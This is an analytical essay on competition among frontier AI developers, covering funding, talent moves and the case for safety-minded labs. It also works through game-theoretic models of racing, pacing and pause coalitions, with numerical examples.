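Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. Its first product, Tinker, helps customers adapt open-weight models. In January 2026 the company was reportedly seeking up to $5 billion more, at a valuation of as much as $50 billion, when two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. A third had already gone to Meta. Renbarger and Weber (2026), in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, suggest that Zoph and Metz may simply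 have preferred the safer choice. OpenAI rehired them without a licensing deal, a payment to investors or anything else that a merger authority would review.

Developers can spend such funding quickly. Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs $150 million a month. At that rate, the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised would last 13 months, before salaries. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* reports that Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion in December 2026 for Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to speed up science with AI. That money would last eight months at the same rate.

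Investors keep funding AI developers partly because they don't know which will win. *The Intelligence Consolidation* (tmychow, 2025) points out that Sequoia Capital has invested in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection, among others, and calls this indecision. The essay estimates that a frontier training run in 2028 will cost about $19 billion, 300 times as much as GPT-4's, and need data centres worth $152 billion to $304 billion. If so, only a few developers can stay at the frontier, and most of these investments will fail. The estimate extrapolates from the growth between two OpenAI models, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but Anthropic's spending commitments, at nearly $901 billion, already exceed them.

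Investors who fund competing developers also drive up staff pay. Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines' first funding round and is a major backer of OpenAI, so it was funding both companies when they competed for the same researchers.

### Comparing the entrants

| Developer | Computing power | Money | Route to customers | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Rented | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Pi chatbot, later businesses | About 60 staff, no new funding |
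| Adept | Rented | Over $410 million from investors | Agents for office tasks | Lost most of its team to Amazon in 2024 |
| Character.AI | Rented | Venture capital, then Google's licence fee | Chat app | Bankrupt, sale pending |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | Suppliers, funds and shareholders | Businesses and programmers | Listed on Nasdaq |
| xAI | Its own data centres | Musk, then SpaceX | Grok and X | Part of SpaceX |
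| DeepSeek | Its parent's chips | Hedge fund, then outside investors | Open-weight models | Still at work |
| Mistral | Partly Microsoft's cloud | ASML and others | Businesses, open-weight models | Still at work |
| Safe Superintelligence | Rented | Venture capital | No product at launch | Open, one founder lost |
| Thinking Machines | Rented | Venture capital | Tool for adapting models | Open, three founders lost |
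| Reflection | SpaceX | Venture capital | Open-weight models | Open |

Money and a capable model don't guarantee a new developer's survival, since Inflection had both. A large audience doesn't guarantee it either, as the case of Character.AI shows. New developers can reach the frontier, as Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did.

The table can't show how likely a new developer is to last, because it includes only companies that became famous. tmychow counts dozens of laboratories that rose and fell in about three years. All four companies that lasted had a rich owner or large investors. That could be why they lasted, but it is impossible to tell without knowing how many forgotten start-ups had the same advantage. The outcomes also depend on the date chosen. Character.AI would have counted as a success in July 2024, a month before Google's deal.

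### The argument for founding a safety-minded developer

Several of these companies began with people who worried about how others were building AI. According to Dubach, Anthropic's founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming with or without them and that a careful company at the frontier could pull its rivals towards better practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The full argument needs three premises:

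1. Other companies will build frontier models anyway.
2. A developer at the frontier has more influence over the industry's norms and the law than an outsider.
3. One more competitor speeds up the others only a little.

The first premise was plausible in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were both training large models, and the later arrival of xAI and DeepSeek supports it. But it doesn't address timing. If safety research needs ten years and a new competitor brings dangerous models forward from year ten to year eight, the competitor does harm even though the models were coming anyway. The premise can also be self-fulfilling, because each founder who enters because others will enter gives the next founder another reason to do the same.

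One piece of evidence for the second premise is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to a model's capabilities. Dubach warns that the companies may have arrived at similar policies separately because they faced the same pressure from regulators. Timing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic influenced its rivals. Better evidence would be a rival adopting a costly precaution only after Anthropic had shown that customers would accept it.

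The evidence on law is weaker. Amodei argued publicly against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject it. A margin that large suggests the ban would have failed without him. He also called for a national transparency law, which Congress had not passed by May 2026.

Anthropic has influenced at least the terms on which it sells its own models. The US Department of Defense asked it to drop a contractual ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily ruled against the department. An advocacy group could not have refused, because it has no models to sell. But the department could turn to other developers, so Anthropic's refusal restrained the government only to the extent that they also refused.

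The third premise no longer fits Anthropic well, though it did when the company had $124 million. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to hurry. The first few people who left would have sped up OpenAI's work if they had stayed, so a defender could argue that the split only moved their effort. But that argument doesn't apply to the money. Investors have put $141 billion into Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and since many of them back several developers at once, it's unlikely that most of this would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

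OpenAI's former leaders and employees have founded Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Adept, so nearly every split has added a well-funded competitor. Even a company that fails can speed up its competitors' work. When Adept co-founder Luan left Amazon, he said that Adept's technology and people now drove work on computer-using agents at every major laboratory. He had an interest in saying so, but two of his co-founders did later join Meta.

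Amodei's refusal to merge with OpenAI can count for or against the argument. Dubach argues that Amodei gave something up by refusing, which proves he meant what he said about safety. But if he wanted influence, he turned down a great deal of it, since a merger would have removed a competitor and put him in charge of the leading developer. He may have doubted that OpenAI's staff and investors would follow him, or he may have wanted to keep his own company, and the refusal doesn't show which.

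### Whether a developer can afford to hold back

The argument also assumes that the new developer will stay careful once caution becomes expensive. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $901 billion are about eleven times its annual run rate, and it owes most of that money whether or not it trains a new model. Some of its suppliers are also becoming shareholders. When it listed, it planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to a group that included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and TSMC. When Anthropic grows, these companies gain from both its orders and its share price.

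Other shareholders can't order Anthropic to speed up, because the founders control most of the votes. Anthropic also has more room to slow down than its commitments suggest. It had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. If it paused training, it could keep selling its existing models. The pause would cost little at first, but the cost would rise as competitors released better models and customers moved to them. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for a few weeks, but might not be able to afford a year.

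Anthropic has nonetheless weakened its earlier promise to pause, and Mowshowitz reads its filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In the filing, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan and warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build it. Safety-minded founders once gave the same reason for entering the race, that others would build the technology if they didn't.

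## How the number of rivals affects safety

Competition among developers lowers prices and gives customers more choice, but it may also push developers to release systems before they have made them safe. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. In most of them, danger grows with the number of rivals, but in at least one it shrinks. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and who suffers from it.

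### A worked contest

In this invented example, *n* equal firms race to build a very powerful AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 1. Each firm puts a fraction *x* of its effort into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the firms' total speed. If it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − *x*. Losing and disaster are both worth 0.

Suppose every rival chooses *x* while one firm chooses *y*. That firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times its chance of avoiding disaster:

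y / (y + (n − 1)x) × (1 − y)

A higher *y* makes the first factor larger and the second smaller. The firm does best where the two effects balance, and because all the firms are alike, *y* equals *x* in equilibrium. Solving for *x* gives

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

This is also the chance that the winner causes a disaster. It is 33 per cent with two firms, 40 with three and 44 with five, and it stays below 50 however many firms compete. A lone firm would take no risk, because it has no rivals to beat.

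Two firms in this contest face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, each expects a third of the prize. If both put only 10 per cent of their effort into speed, each would expect 45 per cent of the prize, but either could then raise its expected share to 54 per cent by speeding up.

The first few rivals raise the risk most. The second firm raises it from zero to 33 per cent, while the sixth adds only about one percentage point. This strengthens the case for founding a safety-minded developer in a field that is already crowded, but not in a field with only one or two firms.

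The number of firms matters far more if all of them eventually release their systems and any of them can cause a disaster. Each firm still chooses the same *x* as before, because it can't make its rivals more careful. But if the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 56 per cent with two firms and 95 per cent with five.

The risk of disaster also depends on how much firms mind losing. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that only the winner can cause a disaster, but that a loser gets half the value of the prize when a rival wins safely, perhaps because everyone benefits from the technology. The risk is then 20 per cent with two firms and 29 per cent with five. Even with five firms, the risk is lower than it is with two firms when the loser gets nothing.

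### What teams know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models a race of this kind. Each team draws a level of capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. When µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

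Armstrong and colleagues call how much teams mind losing "enmity", *e*. Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it and 1 − *e* to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, and a greater role for skill lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the three formulas give these risks:

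| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, teams are safest when they don't know how close their rivals are. If the leading team knows how close its nearest rival is, it knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. An uninformed team can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it has less reason to do so. Lower enmity between teams also reduces the risk. With five uninformed teams, the risk falls from 60 to 20 per cent when enmity is halved.

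Adding teams always increases the risk when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's, but it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

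The last row of the table probably describes frontier developers best, because they can test each other's released models, although they know less about models still in development. But secrecy isn't safer in every respect, because developers who want to slow down together need to see what the others are doing. The economists Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

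*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues set every firm's payoff after a disaster at 0. No firm can do worse than that, so their model can't show firms entering a race in which they expect to lose.

### Racing at a negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that firms may do that. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

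They first examined fragmentation, in which a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the whole industry moves faster and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

They also found a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from AGI. In larger markets, AGI has a negative expected value for firms, but they race anyway.

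The worked contest has a similar cutoff if a disaster costs every firm something, whoever causes it. If that cost is half the value of the prize, the equilibrium share of speed falls to (*n* − 1)/(2.5*n* − 1), because firms have more to lose from a disaster. With two firms, each expects to gain 0.25. With four, the expected gains and losses cancel out, and with six, each firm expects to lose 0.07. A firm that left the six-firm race would expect to lose more, 0.17, because it would give up its chance at the prize and the other five could still cause a disaster.

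Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms race "because other firms are racing". The article suggests that this helps explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions. It might, but they could also believe that their own company is safer than its rivals, or that AGI is worth the risk. Firms race on both sides of the cutoff, so we can't tell from a firm's decision to race which side it thinks it is on.

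In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but make it more dangerous above that size.

The worked contest suggests one reason, if firms care more about gains and losses that come soon than about later ones. With few firms, the race ends well on average. Extra resources bring that ending closer, which makes being in the race worth more and gives each firm less reason to gamble on ending it at once. With many firms, the race ends badly on average, and extra resources bring that ending closer too, so each firm has more reason to gamble on winning right away. In one example, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and each firm would need ten years on average to finish alone if it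 ignored safety. Giving every firm ten times the resources then lowers the risk from 31 to 27 per cent with two firms, but raises it from 34.8 to 35.6 per cent with six.

Proposed limits on computing power could therefore improve safety in a crowded market but harm it in one with two or three developers. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

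Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also examined commitments by firms and government projects. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, they expect its rivals to slow down too. A government project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. But the project would also be another competitor, and a government worried about falling behind another country might tell it to hurry. The researchers claim only that these policies can improve welfare in some environments.

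In their model, firms also have a selfish reason to support regulation. A rule that binds every developer relieves each of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, so a developer that asks for one may sincerely want it out of self-interest.

### How much danger each rival adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to research into stronger models. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but a slow developer may lose the market to a rival.

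| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The figures in the row for three racing developers are assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the reward for arriving early until three developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The other rows follow from those choices. Gan also tried a risk of 25 per cent for three racing developers, and the common rule then lowered it to about 4 per cent. The gap between racing and coordination therefore remains when the assumed risk is much lower, but the percentages are not forecasts.

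Gan's results give less reason for optimism about one firm's restraint than those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, whereas it would fall to 6 per cent if all three slowed to that pace.

### When more rivals make firms careful

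Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a single developer is safest, two rivals are the most dangerous number, and further rivals make everyone more careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which he co-wrote a year later, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms.

In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. A disaster follows if the loosest setting crosses a shared threshold that nobody knows in advance. Scientists on the Manhattan Project faced such a threshold when they wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If there is no disaster, players with looser settings are more likely to win.

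These examples from Polborn's formula assume that the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster and that risk rises in proportion to looseness on safety. If a player twice as strong as its rival is eight times as likely to win, the chance of disaster is 6.7 per cent with two players, 4.5 per cent with five and 2.6 per cent with ten. If relative strength matters far more to who wins, the figures are 42, 32 and 21 per cent.

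Each player is more careful when there are more players, because a small increase in strength is less likely to beat a large field. A disaster still harms each player about as much, since, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". The player with the loosest setting is responsible for all of the extra risk it creates, however many rivals it has. In the worked contest, by contrast, a firm's recklessness matters only if that firm wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join.

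Adding rivals can raise total risk even when each firm becomes more careful. Suppose that in the worked contest every firm loses ten times the value of the prize if a disaster occurs, and that each firm's system can cause one independently. With two firms, each accepts a 2.3 per cent risk of causing a disaster. With five, each accepts only 1.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one disaster rises from 4.6 to 7.5 per cent. Gan reports a similar pattern when each developer carries a fixed hazard of its own. An extra rival can make developers slow down, but total risk still increases at every step from one developer to five.

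The effect of another rival depends largely on whether developers share one dangerous threshold or can fail separately. Frontier developers use similar methods, which makes a shared flaw plausible. But a stolen model or a misconfigured test can cause harm at one company even if the others' systems have no flaw. Each additional developer adds another place where such failures can happen.

The effect of a new rival also depends on how much it wants to win. In Polborn's model, the player who most wants to win determines how careful everyone is, because the others gain nothing by being more careful than the most reckless one. Adding a third player as eager as the first two would lower the risk from 6.7 to 6.1 per cent, but adding one who valued the prize twice as much would raise it to 11.1 per cent.

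### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

In most of these models, firms become more careful when a disaster would harm them more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this deterrent can disappear once a race is under way. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize, and a disaster ruins both players, whichever caused it.

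Suppose, as a simplification, that deployment carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which every firm loses *D*, and that otherwise the first firm to deploy gains *V*. If a firm waits, its rival will deploy instead, so the firm faces the same risk either way and the risk no longer deters it from deploying.

- Deploying is worth 0.8*V* − 0.2*D*.
- Waiting is worth −0.2*D*.

Deploying is better by 0.8*V*, however large *D* is, because the firm faces the same danger either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. A larger *D* widens this region because players expect losses from more deployments but still make the same decisions.

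The cancellation occurs only if the rival is certain to deploy and is no safer than the firm. If the rival's system had only a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, waiting would be worth −0.1*D*, and the firm would wait whenever *D* exceeded eight times *V*. A firm that thinks its rivals are more careful than it is should therefore hold back, but few developers seem to think this of their rivals.

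Tan contrasts this result with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that two players can settle on mutual caution if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Their players choose before the race begins, when the rival might still hold back. Tan's assumption that some rival will deploy becomes more realistic as the number of rivals grows. If each rival independently has an even chance of holding back, the chance that none will deploy falls from 50 per cent with one rival to about 6 per cent with four.

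Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or requiring the winner to share the prize. Liability would have to reach 2*D*, the combined loss of both players. Tan accepts that nobody could collect it after human extinction, but the threat could still deter developers who can't rule out a smaller disaster that courts would survive. Sharing the prize works like lower enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because it makes losing the race less bad.

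Competition can also make firms release products too slowly if they can recover from mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can withdraw a product if its first period on the market shows it is unsafe. Both may release too early if being first is valuable enough. But if their technologies are similar and tests before release are unreliable, each may wait for the other to discover the dangers. Such waiting is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that could kill everyone on its first release.

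### An experiment on falling behind

Laboratory evidence on AI races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 units more whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie.

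Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. A setback wiped out the earnings of a player who had won or tied. In an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect to earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 27 if it was 60 and 7 if it was 90.

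Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60. They found almost no difference, only about 0.03 standard deviations. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results, and it chose Unsafe more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions support this one.)

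They then looked for other explanations they had not specified in advance. The clearest was the rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But when the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

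The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis excludes players' first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead was associated with higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that ignores how lead and previous moves combine, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because reckless players get ahead.

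A game like this can test whether competition leads people to take risks that they would be better off avoiding together, and many participants did take them. This one can't show whether a third rival would make people less careful, because every race had two players. Risky choices also endangered only the player who made them, whereas a disaster at an AI company could harm everyone. The participants were volunteers playing for small sums, and they had no board or safety team to answer to or consult.

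To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some players always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. Others start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their rival's last move. Han's earlier models with other co-authors often left out players who start with Unsafe and then copy, although many participants in the experiment behaved that way.

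When success strongly influences which strategies players copy, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival does best at 60 per cent, and starting with Safe and then copying the rival does best at 90 per cent. Higher risk eventually favours caution here, unlike in Tan's model, because the risk-taker bears the risk and has several rounds in which to reward a careful rival. In Tan's model, players share the risk and the first deployment decides the race. In the version of the evolutionary model that best fits the experiment, success only weakly influences which strategies players copy, and players often switch at random, so it only modestly supports this account of how participants chose.

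### Fewer firms and concentrated power

A government might want fewer developers if more rivals usually mean more danger, but the remaining developers would have enormous power, and fewer outsiders could check their work. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

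Konwinski, a computer scientist, argues that concentration makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a public research commons with enough computing power for scientists to work at the frontier without joining a private company.

Adding rivals could improve safety if their extra checking reduced risk more than their extra racing raised it. Suppose each firm in the original worked contest has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw in the winner's system in time to fix it. Two firms would catch 36 per cent of such flaws and five would catch 67 per cent. If the firms raced as before, the risk would be 21 per cent with two firms and 15 per cent with five.

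But a firm that expects others to catch its mistakes can go faster. Once the firms in this example adjust, the risk is about 33 per cent with either two firms or five, so the larger field is no longer safer. Gan finds a similar but smaller effect. When safety research becomes more productive, developers race faster, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 per cent of the improvement.

Outside checking also depends on access more than on the number of developers. Two companies that had to open their models to independent researchers could face more scrutiny than ten that kept everything secret. Konwinski's argument about error correction therefore supports outside access more strongly than having many frontier developers. Outside access is a weaker answer to his argument about power, because an evaluator who finds a flaw can't necessarily make the company fix it.

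The choice between few and many firms also depends on how bad concentrated power is compared with a disaster. In the original contest, going from five firms to two lowers the risk of disaster by 11 percentage points. If permanent domination by one company were half as bad as a disaster, having fewer firms would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of domination by less than 22 points. Nobody has reliable estimates of either risk, so people who agree on the models can still disagree about the policy.

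Starting with many firms doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed, however. If the winner takes everything, as in Tan's model, one firm ends up dominant whether two firms compete or five, and the extra firms make the race more dangerous. If being first brings only a modest advantage, several firms can survive, and each has less reason to hurry. Making a lead less decisive would therefore reduce both the danger of the race and the risk of domination. In Gan's model, halving how strongly the market rewards early arrival lowers the risk with three developers from 75 to 49 per cent, a slightly larger drop than removing one developer would produce.

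Leads in today's market don't look decisive, though AI that speeds up its owner's research could change that.

Gan also considers a race in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This would satisfy much of Konwinski's demand for openness without reducing the number of developers. But any delay or private research would let a developer get ahead again, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse them. Konwinski's research commons would publish only its own work, and he wants it to be a "heavyweight contender". It would therefore add another competitor to the race unless it put safety ahead of catching up.

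## Can developers agree to slow down together?

In many models of an AI race, every firm would gain if all of them slowed down. But an agreement to slow down still has to give its members a reason to stay in it, and some firms may prefer to keep their pace while the others slow down.

### Which coalitions hold together

A coalition of pausing firms is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors devised this test for price cartels in *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), and Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Let M(k) be what each member gets when the coalition has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The coalition is stable if

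M(k) ≥ O(k − 1) and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

Suppose there are five identical firms. A firm that pauses loses 2.5, and its pause makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the five. No firm would pause alone, because it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1. Following Barrett, suppose also that the members of a coalition decide together and pause only if this leaves them better off as a group. A coalition of two would keep racing, because each member would lose 2.5 and gain 2 by pausing. A coalition of three would pause, because each member would gain 3.

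| Members | Do they pause? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.5 | – |

If one of three members left, the other two would stop pausing and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays. An outsider gets 3 and would get only 1.5 as the fourth member, so it stays out. Larger coalitions are unstable because members gain by leaving. One of four members, for example, could leave and get 3 instead of 1.5, because the remaining three would still pause. So three firms pause, two free-ride, and the five together gain 7.5 instead of the 12.5 that a full pause would bring.

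The three stay together only because the other two would resume if one left. If those two had promised to keep pausing no matter what, the third could leave and get 2. An unconditional promise therefore makes this coalition weaker than a promise to pause only as long as the others do.

Barrett's result is discouraging because the stable coalition is the smallest one that makes pausing worthwhile, so cooperation is widest when the firms have least to gain from it. If a pause cost 1.5, only two of the five firms would pause, and the five together would gain 7 out of a possible 17.5. If it cost 4.5, all five would pause, but their total gain would be 2.5.

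The example also assumes that each firm that pauses makes the world a little safer. If the danger comes from the most advanced system anywhere, three firms can pause and achieve nothing while the other two push ahead. Suppose each firm gets a benefit of 5 if all five pause and nothing otherwise. A coalition of all five is then stable, because a firm that left would end the pause and lose its own net gain of 2.5. But one firm that refuses to join, perhaps in another country, can prevent the pause.

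### When pacing is an equilibrium

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, where the danger depends on the more advanced one. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

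A disaster can happen only when at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a hazard of 0.04 means roughly a 4 per cent chance a year. The hazard can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety, but the calculations below keep it constant.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. If two equal firms start on the threshold, each can expect the following total, measured in years of its starting profit:

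- 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race
- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, which here means moving exactly as fast as the threshold

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard may end them. With *r* at 0.10, α − β at 0.05 and *g* at 0.5, pacing is worth 13.3 years of starting profit. Racing is worth the same when the hazard is 0.025 a year, and less when it is higher.

Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once the hazard exceeds 0.025, but that doesn't mean that they will pace. Suppose the hazard is 0.04, α is 0.15 and β is 0.10, and each firm must choose once and for all:

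| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 13.3, 13.3 | 6.1, 25 |
| A races | 25, 6.1 | 11.1, 11.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that slows down alone doesn't even make itself safer, because its rival's system still creates the danger.

However, the firms in the model can watch each other and respond. If B would respond to A's racing by racing too, A would get about 11.1 from racing instead of 25. That is less than the 13.3 it gets from pacing, so pacing becomes an equilibrium. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does worse by slowing down. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination problem with a good and a bad outcome, and neither firm can bring about the good one by itself.

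Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, whose boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. In the example they are:

| Hazard per year | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Racing only |
| 0.025 to 0.075 | Both |
| Above 0.075 | Pacing only |

Above the upper boundary, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Until the rival catches up, neither firm is above the threshold, and this safe period is worth more to the leading firm than its lead.

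Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.01 and 0.03, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Pacing is harder to sustain once firms have fallen behind on safety. With a hazard of 0.04, two equal firms that are already above the threshold will pause if safety research can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it needs longer, each firm prefers to keep racing despite the danger, so developers who delay an agreement may later find it no longer worth making.

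The firms in this model know the hazard, but real developers have to guess it. A developer whose managers guess below 2.5 per cent a year would refuse to slow down, however high its rival's guess. The model also counts only lost profits. Managers who cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down.

### Slow detection and doubt about a rival

A threat to respond works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, but developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds.

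The longest delay at which pacing can still hold depends heavily on the hazard. In the example, it is about three months at a hazard of 0.026, 16 months at 0.03 and more than four years at 0.04. Secrecy therefore matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent and only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, they stop no later than a capability level at which neither would want to go further even if the other stood still.

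This result can fail when a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps going, so the danger continues. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium. With shorter delays both firms stop, but each would rather stop second, so they stop too late.

Each firm's doubt about whether its rival would ever stop does more damage. The table keeps the earlier values of *r*, α and β but raises the hazard to 0.20, because this model requires the danger to outweigh the growth in profit. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

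| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust below which both firms always race until disaster | Trust up to which they might |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 45% | 84% |
| 5 years | 51% | 60% |
| 1 year | 28% | 28% |

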